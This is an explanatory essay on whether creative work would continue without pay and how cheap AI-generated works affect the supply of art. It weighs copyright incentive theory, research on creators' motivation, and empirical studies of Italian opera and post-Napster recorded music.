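# Making art without pay, and the supply of creative work when AI competes

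## What "unpaid" and "supply" mean

Creative work includes writing, pictures, music, film and anything else people make for others to read, look at or hear. Some people make a living from it, and a great many earn nothing. Some observers therefore conclude that a fall in creators' pay would do the public little harm, because people would keep writing and painting. Whether lower pay would harm the public is partly a question about labour and partly one about copyright, the legal right to stop others from copying a work. People were asking it long before AI.

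Generative AI (software that produces text, images, sound or video on request) has made the question pressing, because a work that competes with a person's now costs almost nothing to make. Google charges software developers eight cents for a full-length song. An image costs about two to twenty-four cents, depending on the model and the size, and a second of video costs five to sixty cents. A songwriter who charges a hundred dollars for a song is charging as much as Google does for more than a thousand. The AI songs may not be a substitute for the songwriter's, but if enough buyers think they are, creators' pay falls, and it then matters whether people will keep making creative work without pay.

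"Unpaid" and "supply" each cover several different things, and it is easy to slide from one to another in the middle of an argument.

### Who counts as unpaid

Unpaid creation means making a work without receiving or expecting payment for it, whatever pays the maker's living costs. A schoolteacher who paints on Sundays fits the definition because the salary is only for teaching.

A novelist who gets a $2,000 advance for two years of work is underpaid rather than unpaid, because even a low fee can be the reason someone finishes a book or writes the one a publisher asked for. A composer living on a foundation's grant is also paid, since the foundation is paying for the music even if no listener is. But a composer whose spouse covers the rent is doing unpaid creation, because the spouse's wages don't depend on whether the composer writes another string quartet.

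Some payment is easy to miss because it is indirect. *An Economic Analysis of Copyright Law* (Landes and Posner, 1989) points out that professors who publish may earn higher salaries than those who do not, and may also get consulting work. A professor who writes an article for no royalty, but with a promotion in mind, expects payment for it.

The hardest case is speculative work, which a person does for nothing now in the hope of income later. A band records a demo at its own expense, or a graduate works for free on a film set to get the next job. From outside, this looks like a hobby. Brook, O'Brien and Taylor, who write about jobs in the cultural sector, contrast what "free" work means to people of different ages, classes and career stages. A retired accountant may sing in an unpaid chorus for pleasure, while a 22-year-old music graduate sings in the same chorus in the hope of paid work.

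If nobody could earn money from singing, the accountant would still turn up next week. The graduate might not, because the chance of being paid later would be gone. So a count of the works people make without pay today overstates how many would still be made if pay disappeared, possibly by a lot. The size of the error depends on how much of today's unpaid work is made in the hope of later pay, which nobody can tell from the works themselves.

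Whether the audience pays is also separate from whether the creator is paid. Viewers watch a broadcast drama for free, but advertisers cover the writers' fees, so the drama is not evidence that people will write dramas without pay. A photographer, by contrast, may receive nothing for pictures posted on a site that charges advertisers to appear beside them.

### Works made, works published, works used

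"Supply" can mean any of three quantities. Creation is the number of works people make, including those they never release. Publication is the number they release to others. Use is the number that an audience reads, views or hears.

A hypothetical website for short stories has a fixed group of readers. A story counts as used if at least a hundred people read it.

| | Stories finished | Stories posted | Stories with 100 readers |
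|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1,000 | 600 | 200 |
| Year 2 | 1,200 | 400 | 180 |
| Year 3 | 8,000 | 7,000 | 150 |

In the second year, writing becomes a fashionable hobby and people finish more stories, so creation rises. But the site also drops its small fee and lays off its editor, and publication falls because fewer writers bother to polish a draft and post it. In the third year, some members start generating stories with AI, and publication goes up more than seventeenfold. Readers have no more time than before and spread it over a far longer list, so fewer stories reach a hundred people. Someone who counted only postings would miss this decline.

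The table also doesn't show who wrote the stories. Suppose that people wrote 350 of the 7,000 stories posted in the third year, and 90 of the 150 that found readers. Human writers would then have produced less and reached a smaller audience than the year before. If competition from AI-made work caused the fall, it is called displacement, a term that also covers lost income. Whether the public is "short" of stories depends on whether readers find the other 60 as good. A reader who doesn't care who wrote a thriller may still care very much who wrote a memoir.

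The gap between publication and use is already visible in music. The streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, but they account for only 1 to 3% of its streams (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). Deezer keeps these tracks out of its recommendations, which presumably lowers their share of streams.

Use comes closest to measuring what the public gets out of creative work, but it is a rough guide because twelve people may treasure a story that never reaches a hundred readers. Publication is far easier to count, which is probably why it appears so often in arguments about abundance.

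### Why the first copy is the expensive one

The usual reason for thinking that pay matters is the incentive theory of copyright, which holds that creators and publishers would produce too little without exclusive rights. Its basic argument relies on only three facts about costs and prices.

Making a work for the first time is expensive. Landes and Posner call this the cost of expression, and for a book it consists mainly of the author's time, plus editing and typesetting. Further copies are cheap, and digital copies cost close to nothing. If anyone may copy and sell the work, competition pushes the price down to roughly the cost of making one more copy, which leaves nothing to pay for the writing.

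Suppose a novel costs F = $50,000 to write and edit, counting the wages the author gave up. Each copy costs c = $0.10 to deliver, the price is p = $10, and q = 6,000 people buy it. Landes and Posner's condition for the book to exist is that expected income, less the cost of the copies, at least equals the cost of expression:

(p − c) × q ≥ F

Here the left side is $9.90 × 6,000, or $59,400, so the author writes the book. Suppose a rival then buys one copy and sells duplicates for $5. Another rival sells them for $1, and competition pushes the price towards ten cents, the cost of making a copy. At that price the left side is zero however many copies sell, so an author who expects this won't write the book. Copyright blocks the rivals, which keeps the price above the cost of a copy and lets the author recover F.

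Risk makes the problem worse, because authors pay F before anyone knows whether the book will sell. If only one such book in four finds buyers and the others sell nothing, the successful one has to bring in $200,000, or about 20,200 sales at that margin, to cover the cost of all four. A copier can wait to see which book succeeds and copy only that one.

The right also has drawbacks. A reader who would have paid $3 for the novel goes without, and later writers who want to borrow from it must get permission, pay or avoid using it. Under the theory, incentives therefore have to be balanced against access. Abramowicz (2012) summarizes this position on both as "the more, the merrier": more works are better, and so is more access. This is a claim about quantities, and the short-story site shows why it matters which quantity is meant.

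Critics have doubted how much of this protection authors need since at least Stephen Breyer's 1970 article *The Uneasy Case for Copyright*. In the inequality, that doubt concerns F. *Identifying the Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Copyright Policy* (Lutes 2025), a volume by economists edited for the US Copyright Office, counts whatever a creator gives up by creating as a cost, even when no money changes hands. But a person who would rather write than do anything else with an evening gives up very little. Their F may be close to zero, in which case they will write the book even if it earns nothing. F varies between authors. In Landes and Posner's account, people keep adding works, starting with those that cost least to create, until the last one only just covers its cost. A fall in pay therefore eliminates only the works that cost the most to create. So whether art needs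 payment depends on how many of the works people value have a low F.

A work must also be developed and released before it reaches an audience. De Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Waldfogel (2024), in *Intellectual Property and Creative Machines*, separate the incentive to create from the incentive to develop and release. Some people write novels they never publish, and they don't need copyright to motivate them. Love of the work might also be enough to get a movie script written, but filming it takes a large investment, and investors may hold back if others can freely copy the result.

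### The two ways AI enters

AI makes works cheaper to produce, which lowers F. It also adds competing works, which lowers the number of buyers (q) or the price they will pay (p).

De Rassenfosse and colleagues describe two ways software can make creative work cheaper to produce. It may generate the whole work, or it may help a person with part of one, for instance by turning a writer's bullet points into flowing text. In either case, other things being equal, a smaller reward is enough to get the work made.

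AI can compete with human work without copying it. Lutes gives the example of recording artists, who often buy songs from songwriters. If AI can supply good enough songs for much less money, some artists will take them, and songwriters will lose sales even though no AI song resembles any of theirs. The same cheap songs may let a beginner who could never have afforded a songwriter make a record, so AI can add human work as well as displace it.

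Copyright is designed to prevent copying, not this sort of competition. Landes and Posner stress that someone who independently creates the same work does not infringe. An AI output that closely reproduces a particular song may well infringe, but many different songs in the same style mostly just add competition. Landes and Posner had already noted that demand for any one work falls as the number of works grows.

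At a margin of $9.90 a copy, the novel in the earlier example needs about 5,050 buyers to cover its $50,000 cost. If AI tools cut the cost to $30,000, it needs about 3,030. If rival works then shrink its readership from 6,000 to 4,000, the author still makes a profit. If they shrink it to 2,500, the book loses money, even though it cost much less to write. The theory alone doesn't determine which happens, because the answer depends on how far costs fall and how many readers leave.

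In *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026) model a platform that sells both creators' content and AI-generated content. They deliberately leave out AI tools that reduce creators' own costs. That is a fair way to isolate the effect of competition, but it would be a poor way to forecast the total number of works. Lutes warns that looking at one effect by itself can mislead.

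Creators can also go unpaid without losing a sale. *Market Design for AI* (2026) starts from the complaint that AI companies have largely gathered creators' work for training without consent or payment, and argues that this weakens the incentive to create. The missing payment is income that is never added to the left side of the inequality. Sales fall only later, if the creator's buyers switch to the trained model's output.

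### A nurse, an illustrator and a documentary maker

Three invented people make the question more concrete. What would each of them stop doing if art paid nothing?

The first is a nurse who earns a living at a hospital and posts fan fiction online for free. Fan fiction borrows the characters and settings of existing books or television series. A long story takes perhaps 200 hours of evenings and no cash. If art paid nothing, the nurse would probably notice no change at first, because money was never the reward. Readers' comments may have been, and the nurse could get fewer of them if machine-written stories filled the site. The nurse might then keep writing but stop posting. Somebody paid for the television series the stories borrow from, though, and without new series there would be less to write fan fiction about.

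A freelance illustrator draws book covers, magazine pictures and packaging, and lives on the fees. In spare hours the illustrator also draws birds, for no one in particular. Without pay, the commissioned work would stop at once, since hardly anyone draws and revises a cereal box for the love of it. The bird drawings might continue, but only in the time left over from a new full-time job. The number of pictures could fall only modestly, but the kind of picture would change completely. The illustrator's skill at drawing birds might also suffer if commissions had provided the practice. AI gives the illustrator a faster way to produce sketches, but it also gives clients a cheap alternative to hiring the illustrator.

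The documentary maker wants to spend a year following a court case, which requires a camera operator, a sound recordist, an editor, travel, insurance and the rights to archive footage. Say the film costs $250,000, including $50,000 for the maker's own time. The maker could care enough about the subject to work for nothing, but that would remove only the $50,000 and leave $200,000 to cover. The sound recordist has rent to pay and may not care about the case. AI might reduce the editing bill, but it cannot record what happened in the courtroom. If art paid nothing and no grant or donor stepped in, the maker would still have the idea, an outline and possibly some interviews shot on a phone, but the film would not get made.

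## The argument that art does not need payment

The nurse would go on writing without pay, but the documentary maker could not go on filming. Someone who thinks falling pay would cost the public little must believe that most of the creative work people care about is more like the nurse's stories than like the film. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Many creators work for reasons other than money.
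2. Those reasons would survive the loss of pay.
3. Creators would still have the time and the means to work.
4. What they made would reach the public and would include the kinds of work the public values.

If all four claims are true, supply would not fall much. Creation depends on the first three, and publication and use depend on all four.

The best-known defences of the argument come from American law professors who wrote about copyright before generative AI existed. They focused on the claims about motive, and mostly criticised something narrower than pay, such as longer copyright terms. In 1998 Congress had extended copyright to 70 years after the author's death, partly on the ground that authors needed the incentive. Stephen Breyer, by then a Supreme Court justice, replied that twenty more years of royalties so far in the future were worth almost nothing to a person deciding whether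 to write. At 5% interest, $100 that arrives in 80 years is worth about $2 today. This is a good argument against longer copyright, but an author who doesn't care about that $2 may still depend on next year's advance.

### Why people make art for little money

Zimmerman (2011), in *Copyrights as Incentives*, concludes from artists' low earnings that love of the work motivates them more than money does. A typical Canadian visual artist made about $8,000 from art in 2005, when the poverty line for a single person in a large city was $20,800. Between 1990 and 2005, these artists' average earnings fell by 32%, while earnings across the Canadian labour force rose by 9%. An American survey reported in 1983 put the median writer's income from writing at $4,775 a year, a little under $5 an hour. Zimmerman finds it hard to believe that people who cared mainly about money would accept such low earnings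 for so long.

The figures suggest that money is a poor explanation for why people become artists, but they are weaker evidence that artists could do without it. A painter who sells $8,000 of pictures a year may spend most of that on canvas and studio rent. Losing that income could force the painter to stop, even though it was never enough to live on.

Tushnet (2009), in *Economies of Desire*, focuses more on what it feels like to make things. The novelist Margaret Atwood collected more than seventy answers to why writers write, and Tushnet points out that only two mention making money. Many of the others describe a compulsion. Tushnet then compares professional authors with people who write fan fiction, who mostly cannot sell their stories because someone else owns the characters. Both groups describe writing as a love affair or an addiction. Steven Brust, a commercially successful fantasy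 author, wrote an unauthorized novel based on the television series *Firefly* and gave it away, explaining that he couldn't help himself. Brust is only one case, and he had income from other books, but his example shows that the same person may write both for money and for free.

Tushnet also objects to economists treating the desire to create as a fixed taste. She says this desire grows as people satisfy it, and that social conditions can strengthen or destroy it. This supports the argument in one way, because a person who starts writing for fun may end up wanting to write more. But it also means the desire could weaken if conditions got worse.

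Jessica Silbey's *The Eureka Myth* (2015) draws on interviews with artists, scientists, and people who do business with them. Her interviewees tended to say they began out of curiosity or pleasure in the work. Intellectual property mostly came into their stories later, once they had something to sell or a reputation to protect.

A different kind of argument comes from Benkler, in *Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and The Nature of the Firm* (2002). He wanted to explain why thousands of volunteers write free software and build encyclopedias together. He describes the reward a person gets from any activity as a sum:

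R = M + H + SP

M is money, H is the pleasure of the activity itself, and SP is the social and psychological reward, such as respect or companionship. People choose according to the total, so someone may prefer an unpaid activity to a paid one if H and SP are large enough.

Benkler's main addition is that almost any motive is enough to get someone to contribute when the contribution is small. Volunteers for NASA marked craters on maps of Mars in sessions as short as five minutes. A project that needs 30,000 hours of work can be done by 15,000 people who each give two hours. Paying for such small pieces might even cost more in paperwork than the pieces are worth.

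Benkler's argument only works for projects that split into parts people can do separately and then combine easily. People can write encyclopedia articles separately, but whoever writes chapter nine of a novel has to have the first eight in mind. So the argument explains some very large unpaid projects, but it gives much less reason to expect one person to put 2,000 unpaid hours into a book.

Johnson (2012), in *Intellectual Property and the Incentive Fallacy*, goes furthest. He rejects the general assumption that people need outside rewards to create. He would phase out copyright, then bring back narrow rights only for industries that could show they needed them.

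Johnson draws some of his evidence from the United States, where until 1989 authors had to at least print a notice on published copies to get a copyright, and most didn't bother. In the 1790s they claimed copyright in only 10 to 20% of eligible works. Researchers who checked works published in San Francisco between 1850 and 1870 found the notice on fewer than 14%. He infers that at least half of all works, and quite possibly more than 90%, would exist without copyright.

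That may be roughly right about copyright, but it doesn't show that the creators were unpaid. A circus that ordered a poster paid the artist whether or not the poster carried a copyright notice, and a minister who published a sermon had a salary. Johnson acknowledges that advertising and sponsorship can reward creators without copyright. A count of titles also gives a handbill the same weight as a novel.

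### What creators say and what they would do

Asking novelists why they write does not reveal how much they would write without pay. Suppose a novelist who lives on advances writes for 30 hours a week and truthfully says it is all for love. If the advances stop and the novelist takes a full-time job that leaves only eight hours a week for writing, output falls by nearly three-quarters, even though the novelist still loves the work.

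Artists' answers about their motives also call for caution, because interviewers mostly talk to people who stayed in the arts, and few artists gain anything by saying they did it for the money. Zimmerman cites the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, whose creative interviewees said they would tend to choose work they loved over work that paid. She adds in a footnote that they presumably had some way of covering their basic needs. She also mentions a friend, a struggling actress, who sheepishly admitted to writing romance novels solely to get through lean periods.

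Defenders of the argument can reply that they also rely on what people do. Gerard Manley Hopkins, a Jesuit priest, wrote poems around his parish work and teaching, and most of them appeared in print only after his death. Fan writers spend hundreds of hours on stories they know they can't sell. This behavior is much better evidence than an interview, and it seems enough to establish that many people create for reasons other than money.

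It still doesn't show what paid creators would do, because people who already work for nothing are the least likely to stop. James Boyle, a law professor whom Tushnet quotes, suggests that each person has a "reserve price" at which they will turn off the television and make something. The nurse's is zero, while the illustrator's may be zero for birds and several hundred dollars for a cereal box. We can't tell from Hopkins's poems or the fan stories how many of today's paid works have a reserve price close to zero.

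In *Is Efficient Copyright a Reasonable Goal?*, the economist Liebowitz (2011) calls the claim that creators don't need payment largely unfounded. He points to the large body of evidence that people produce more of things that take time and energy when the pay goes up. That evidence puts the burden of proof on those who think art is different, but doesn't prove them wrong. Liebowitz also counts fame and the boost to future sales as forms of payment, which makes it easier to defend the claim that creators respond to payment but makes the claim less informative about how they respond to cash.

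### Can pay get in the way?

Zimmerman and Johnson also make the bolder claim that money can damage the wish to create. In this effect, called motivational crowding-out, an outside reward weakens intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake. If the effect were strong enough, a fall in pay might do little harm to creative work, or even improve it.

The psychologist Edward Deci published the best-known early experiment in 1971. He had 24 students build shapes out of puzzle blocks over three sessions. In the second session he paid half of them a dollar for each shape they completed, and he never paid the other half. During each session he told the students to do as they liked and left the room for eight minutes. An observer timed how long they kept playing with the puzzle.

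| | Free time on the puzzle, session 1 | Free time on the puzzle, session 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Students paid in session 2 | 248 seconds | 199 seconds |
| Students never paid | 214 seconds | 242 seconds |

The students who had received money lost some interest once it stopped, while the others became slightly more interested. With so few students, this difference could fairly easily be due to chance. Johnson says the experiment showed that people did worse at the puzzle when offered cash, but the timings in the table measure how much they wanted to carry on.

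Teresa Amabile, another psychologist, studied the quality of creative work. In one experiment, which Zimmerman describes, 95 women at Stanford who were not artists made collages. Amabile told some of them that experts would evaluate the results. Experts rated the collages by women who expected a judgement of their creativity as less creative than those by women who expected no evaluation. In a later study, practising artists submitted a random selection of their works, some of them commissioned. Experts who didn't know which works were commissioned rated the commissioned ones as less creative overall. The more constrained an artist had felt by a commission, the lower the rating tended to be.

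These results are weak evidence about copyright or pay in general. The collage experiment involved a threat of judgement and no money. A commission combines money with instructions, and the artists' own reports suggest that the instructions caused at least some of the harm. Deci and Amabile both think rewards do damage when people feel controlled by them. A royalty on an uncommissioned novel comes with few instructions, and so does a grant that lets a composer write whatever they like.

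Later reviews give the effect some support. In 1999 Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan pooled 128 experiments and concluded that tangible rewards substantially reduce intrinsic motivation. The main types of expected reward cut the free time people spent on the task by about 0.3 to 0.4 of a standard deviation. Unexpected bonuses did not have this effect, nor did rewards for dull tasks, in which people had little interest to lose. Judy Cameron and David Pierce, however, had argued in 1994 that money does harm only when it isn't tied to how well people perform.

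*Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance* (Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford, 2014) pooled forty years of research from schools, workplaces and other settings. It found that intrinsic motivation was the better predictor of the quality of people's work, and incentives the better predictor of the quantity. If that holds for art, lower pay would reduce the number of works more than their quality, which would weaken the argument that the number would not fall much.

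Deci's third session is more of a problem for the argument. In it, he stopped paying students he had paid earlier, which is roughly what happens to a professional whose market disappears. They ended up less interested in the puzzle than they were before being paid. If the same is true of careers, an illustrator who has drawn for money for ten years may be less likely to continue for free than someone who never charged. A few minutes with a puzzle is weak evidence about a career, and the illustrator's interest might recover over time. But it is a mistake to cite crowding-out as a reason to expect that professionals would happily work for free.

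Liebowitz considers what would follow if artists would work for nothing. He describes economically efficient copyright as giving creators just enough to get them to work. If they needed nothing, that standard would justify banning payments to them, and if they produced more when they earned less, it would justify taxing them. He finds both conclusions unacceptable, since governments don't try to take whatever other workers earn above the minimum needed to keep them working. His argument shows that even if artists would work without pay, that is a bad reason not to pay them. It doesn't refute the claim that they would.

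### Pay as recognition

Money can also strengthen other motives. In Benkler's model, payment may raise or lower the social reward, depending on what people take the payment to mean. A dinner guest who pulls out a chequebook at the end of the meal insults the host. But a lawyer's high fee is a mark of respect, and an academic gains prestige from a grant because other academics competed for it.

Artists often seem to take payment as a sign that their work has value. A first-time novelist who gets an advance learns that a stranger thinks the book is worth paying to publish. If advances disappeared, the novelist would lose that encouragement along with the money, so a motive to write that seems independent of pay might fade too.

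The reply is that recognition doesn't have to come as money. Fan writers get it from readers' comments, and Johnson cites research suggesting that positive feedback and gratitude support intrinsic motivation. This seems convincing for hobbyists, but comments may not be enough for someone who has thought of themselves as a professional for years, and none of these authors tests whether they would be.

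Benkler's model also predicts that people will react differently to pay. Extra money matters little to someone who is well off, or who has finished the day's work and is treating the evening as leisure, so payment may put them off if it makes the activity feel less like fun or friendship. For someone who needs the money, the pay can easily outweigh that loss. Experiments on financially comfortable volunteers may therefore be a poor guide to how freelancers who need the income respond to pay.

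### The hope of being paid later

Some people work unpaid in the hope of earning money later, like the music graduate who sings in the chorus. The economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole explained free software partly in this way, arguing that programmers who give code away gain a reputation that leads to better jobs. Benkler accepts that this happens, and notes that about two-thirds of the software industry's revenue came from services such as customizing programs. A programmer known for good free code therefore had many ways to earn money from it, far more than a poet has.

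F. M. Scherer, another economist, compares creative work to a lottery. Suppose 1,000 people each write a novel in the hope of a $1 million film deal that only one of them will get. The average prize is $1,000, but 999 of them earn nothing. A survey of their incomes would make it look as though money did not motivate them. If the deal then shrank to $100,000, some of the 999 might give up, even though their own earnings had not changed. This is a problem for arguments like Zimmerman's, which start from how little most artists earn.

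Zimmerman argues that the odds are too bad for the lottery to explain much, and Scherer guessed that for most artists the jackpot was more a pleasant extra than a necessary incentive. She also doubts that the law should go to great lengths to encourage people who are "determinedly unrealistic". That doubt is about good policy, though, and an unrealistic hope can still lead someone to write a novel.

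Some evidence suggests that hope of income isn't the only reason people create without pay. Benkler observes that two of the most successful free software projects did not publish the names of individual contributors, which makes it hard to build a reputation through them. Johnson cites a survey of 684 programmers in which the strongest and most common motive was how creative they felt while working on a project. Fan writers are the clearest case, because most of them write stories they can't legally sell, although a few may see it as practice for a paid career. None of these authors estimates how much unpaid work depends on the hope of later income, and the share probably varies a great deal between a fan forum and a film school.

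### Publishers and studios

Publishers and studios would still need to be paid even if every author wrote for nothing. Barnett (2013) bases his defence of copyright in *Copyright Without Creators* on this point alone. He grants that some artists need no financial incentive, but somebody still has to select, distribute and market what they make. This work is expensive and often fails, and the firms that do it are in business for profit. In Barnett's view, copyright exists mainly to support these firms.

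The objection concerns publication and use, and does not dispute the claims about artists' motives. People can write manuscripts for the love of writing, but that doesn't provide the money to pay someone to read 500 of them and pick the best three.

Zimmerman, Tushnet and Johnson all concede that payment matters for some creative work. Tushnet says that incentives matter especially for intermediaries. Zimmerman accepts that publishers and others need exclusive rights for some period to recover their costs, and expects the hope of profit to be a major factor in the decision to make a film. Johnson agrees that virtually all big-budget films and television series almost certainly needed outside rewards. *Spider-Man 3*, for example, had an acknowledged budget of $258 million. Johnson also points out that much of the work on a big film, such as driving trucks and sawing boards, is not something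 people do out of creative passion.

Johnson has three replies. One is that people who love creative work accept lower wages for it, which makes it cheaper for companies to produce. He thinks many actors would work for very little if their union allowed it. Lower wages for actors help studios, but studios still have to pay other workers, such as truck drivers.

He also expects crowdfunding, in which many people each give a small amount online, to replace some commercial investment. By 2012 it had paid for full-length films, including *Blue Like Jazz*, which raised $345,992 from 4,495 backers. *Spider-Man 3*, however, cost almost 750 times as much. Crowdfunding is also a form of payment, so although it could replace copyright as a source of money, it does not show that art can do without money.

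Johnson's best reply is that production costs keep falling. Home computers could already do much of the work in music and books that once took a recording studio or a printing firm, and he predicted that a group of friends might one day make a film like Disney's $170 million *Tron: Legacy* on a hobby budget. This looked far-fetched in 2012. At the highest price Google now charges for AI video, 60 cents a second, two hours of footage costs $4,320. A usable film would take many discarded attempts and much skilled work, and AI video can't help the documentary maker in the courtroom. Still, for films that don't need to record real events, Johnson's prediction about production costs is starting to look reasonable.

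Cheaper production doesn't remove Barnett's objection, though. He argues that digital technology cut the cost of making and distributing work in some media, while the cost of screening and marketing it stayed the same or rose. This is plausible because when anyone can make a film, there are more films to sort through and more competition for each viewer. If AI continues the trend, a shortage of people whose job is to find good films may be a bigger problem than a shortage of films. Unpaid reviewers and recommendation software could do some of that work, but nothing in the psychology of artists shows that they would do enough.

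### Time, means and an audience

Zimmerman gives the example of British poetry, which lost its market when it fell out of fashion during the nineteenth century. Poets typically had to pay for publication. Matthew Arnold kept writing while he earned his living as a school inspector, but fewer people could afford to spend much time on verse. The literary scholar Lee Erickson says poetry became "a gentleman's avocation", suited to people like Robert Browning who had an independent income.

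At least some people still wanted to write poems after the loss of pay, but poets had less time to write them. Tushnet similarly says that rewards affect which creators can afford to do what they want. Interviews and laboratory experiments can't measure this effect, which requires figures on artists' working hours, their other jobs and who pays their rent.

Whether unpaid work would reach the public and include what the public values is a separate question. A thousand new poems would not make up for a missing documentary if people wanted to see the documentary. Answering the question requires evidence of what people publish without pay and who reads or watches it.

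## What happened when copyright income rose or fell

Past changes in copyright income are better evidence than artists' accounts of their motives, because they show what working professionals did when their income changed.

To test fairly whether income affects creative output, researchers need a case where income changed for an outside reason, such as a war or an invention. Otherwise, income and output could rise together even if no musician cared about money, because record companies earn more when musicians make good records. Researchers also need a comparison group, because output may have been rising or falling anyway. Economists often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an exposed group with the change in a less exposed one. They also need some measure of quality as well as a count of works.

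Few episodes come close to this. In *Copyright and Creative Incentives*, a review of the evidence, law professor Sprigman (2017) attributes the shortage partly to treaties that have made copyright law similar in most major countries.

### Italian opera after Napoleon

Lombardy and Venetia adopted copyright in 1801, after Napoleon's army occupied northern Italy. Six other Italian states did not begin to follow until about 25 years later. The timing of military victories decided which states got copyright first, and presumably had nothing to do with how many operas people were writing.

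Giorcelli and Moser (2020), in *Copyrights and Creativity*, compared opera production in states with and without copyright and found that copyright increased the number and quality of new operas. Sprigman gives figures from an earlier draft, which covered 2,598 operas that premiered between 1770 and 1900. In that draft, output rose by about 150% in the two states with copyright and by about 54% in the others. The number of historically popular operas rose 4.6-fold, and the number that still had a full-length recording on sale in 2014 rose tenfold. So few operas from the period are still recorded that a handful of composers could account for the tenfold rise.

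The study's main weakness is that composers could move between states, so it may overstate how much new opera Italy as a whole gained. Between 1801 and 1821, 43 composers born outside Lombardy premiered an opera there, and 13 born outside Venetia premiered one there. All the other states together attracted five. Suppose Milan and Naples each stage ten new operas a year, and a composer who writes two a year moves from Naples to Milan. Milan then stages twelve and Naples eight, so a difference-in-differences calculation would attribute four extra operas to copyright, although Italy's total is still twenty. The moves are still evidence that composers cared about income, or at least about working where they could earn it.

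Lunney (2026), in *Reflections on the Use and Misuse of Economic Analysis in Copyright*, doubts that we can learn much about modern copying from opera. Anyone can copy a song file with a click, but a rival who copies an opera still has to hire singers and an orchestra, rehearse them and find a venue, so the rival can't undercut the original production by much. That seems right for two theatres in the same city. But a composer could lose income without being undercut, because a theatre a hundred miles away might stage the opera without paying. With copyright, the composer could charge that theatre a fee, at least where the law applied.

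### Recorded music after Napster

Napster, a service for swapping music files over the internet, appeared in 1999. Sprigman reports that the revenue of the main American record labels, adjusted for inflation, then fell by more than 60%. This is nearly the reverse of the Italian case, since copyright law stayed in place but became much harder to enforce.

The economist Joel Waldfogel asked whether the supply of good new music fell as well. He used critics' retrospective lists of the best music of several years or decades. Counting the albums that sold, say, 5,000 copies wouldn't have worked, because once people can download music for free, an album has to be better than before to sell that many. Each list has a limited length, so the useful information is which years its entries come from. In the first of two studies, which Sprigman describes, Waldfogel found no sign that file sharing had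 reduced the number of good new records or of new artists.

Waldfogel (2012), in *Copyright Protection, Technological Change, and the Quality of New Products*, added two measures of quality based on sales and radio airplay. If one year's music is better than another's, it should sell more and get more airplay at the same age. For example, a song from 1995 heard in 2004 and a song from 1999 heard in 2008 were both nine years old, so age can't explain a difference in airplay between them. He found no fall in quality after 1999, and both new measures suggested a rise. According to *Copyright Protection and the Quality of Recorded Music Since Napster*, a summary from the American economics research organisation NBER, the airplay measure shows that quality rose during the 1960s, fell until at least 1985 and rose substantially after 1999.

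These measures of publication and use mainly cover music that critics, buyers or radio stations noticed, so they would miss a fall in the number of obscure but decent albums. A more serious problem is that file sharing reached the whole industry at about the same time. Waldfogel had no unaffected group of musicians, so he could compare the years after 1999 only with earlier years. Careers also take time to build. A guitarist who was already good in 1999 might have kept recording through the 2000s, even if a teenager who would have become a musician trained as an electrician instead.

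### Stars who earned more and made less

Lunney, in *Copyright's Excess* (2018), studied American recorded music over a longer period, from 1961 to 2015. Revenue rose for most of that time and then collapsed. He found fewer and worse hits in the boom years, the opposite of what we would expect if more money led to more and better music.

Sprigman's review of Lunney's book in Jotwell, an online law journal, gives some of the figures. The number of new albums released in the United States nearly doubled between 1999 and 2012, from 38,857 to 76,882, while revenue fell by almost 80% after adjusting for inflation. None of Lunney's measures of quality rose with revenue, and some fell as revenue rose. In the 1990s, when the industry was at its richest, top artists made fewer studio albums and had fewer hits in the first ten years of their careers than top artists did in the 1960s or the 2000s. Lunney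 accepts that high revenue draws new musicians into the industry, but calculates that the top artists' lost output outweighs this gain.

Lunney (2025), in *Copyright, Incentives, and Popular Music Composition*, repeated the analysis for songwriters and found no link between revenue and the number of new writers of hit songs. Higher revenue was associated with lower-quality hits and less output from those new writers. He ran hundreds of regressions looking for a positive link between revenue and output. One measure showed one, but it wasn't robust, and he expected to find one by chance with that many attempts.

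Because the songwriter study runs to 2022, its result makes it harder to argue that the damage to new careers was just slow to appear. But both studies follow people who had hits. Someone who gave up at 24 because the money had gone would not appear in the data, except perhaps indirectly, through a lower count of newcomers.

The comparison between decades is also imprecise. By 1995, stars made music videos, and their promotional campaigns were longer and their tours bigger than in 1965. Until late 1998, a song had to be on sale as a single to enter *Billboard* magazine's Hot 100, so a popular album track from the 1990s might never have counted as a hit. This rule can't explain why stars made fewer albums, but it makes the hit counts less convincing. Sprigman, who admires the book, considers its adjustment for quality the part most open to challenge.

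### Why the results don't contradict each other

In a 2026 article, Lunney counts two studies in which copyright seems to have increased output and about half a dozen studies of music after file sharing that found no evidence of a loss. He finds the music studies the most persuasive, but admits this may be because he wrote some of them. He concludes that society would be better off with less copyright.

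The Italian and American findings can both be right, because they concern different changes. The Italian composers went from no copyright to some, while the American musicians started with a great deal and lost part of its value. The opera data also cover a change to existing copyright, and they suggest that the first few years of protection can matter a lot even if later years don't. The first law protected operas for the composer's life plus ten years, and Sprigman reports that a later extension to life plus forty had no clear effect on the number or quality of operas.

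The effect of a change in copyright income also depends on who receives the money. Lunney cites figures showing that the top 10% of albums take 98.5% of sales. If a hit has a billion streams and an obscure song has 15,000, both paid at the same rate, a change in copyright that brings the obscure song one more dollar brings the hit about $66,667. If the obscure songwriter needed that dollar to carry on, copyright is an expensive way to provide it. A fall in revenue likewise takes most of its dollars from people who would have recorded anyway, so total income can fall a long way before many songs are lost.

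Economists also have a standard explanation for why Lunney's stars recorded less when they earned more. Higher pay makes another hour of work more rewarding, but it also makes people rich enough to work less. Suppose a singer wants $200,000 a year. That takes two albums a year at $100,000 each, but only one at $200,000. The singer may love music as much as ever and simply not need the money from another record, so this isn't motivational crowding-out.

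This example stops working if pay falls far enough. At $10,000 an album, the singer would need to make twenty a year, which is impossible, and would probably get a job instead. Lower pay may lead a star who has been coasting to work more, but a painter who earns $8,000 a year from art has no spare income to lose.

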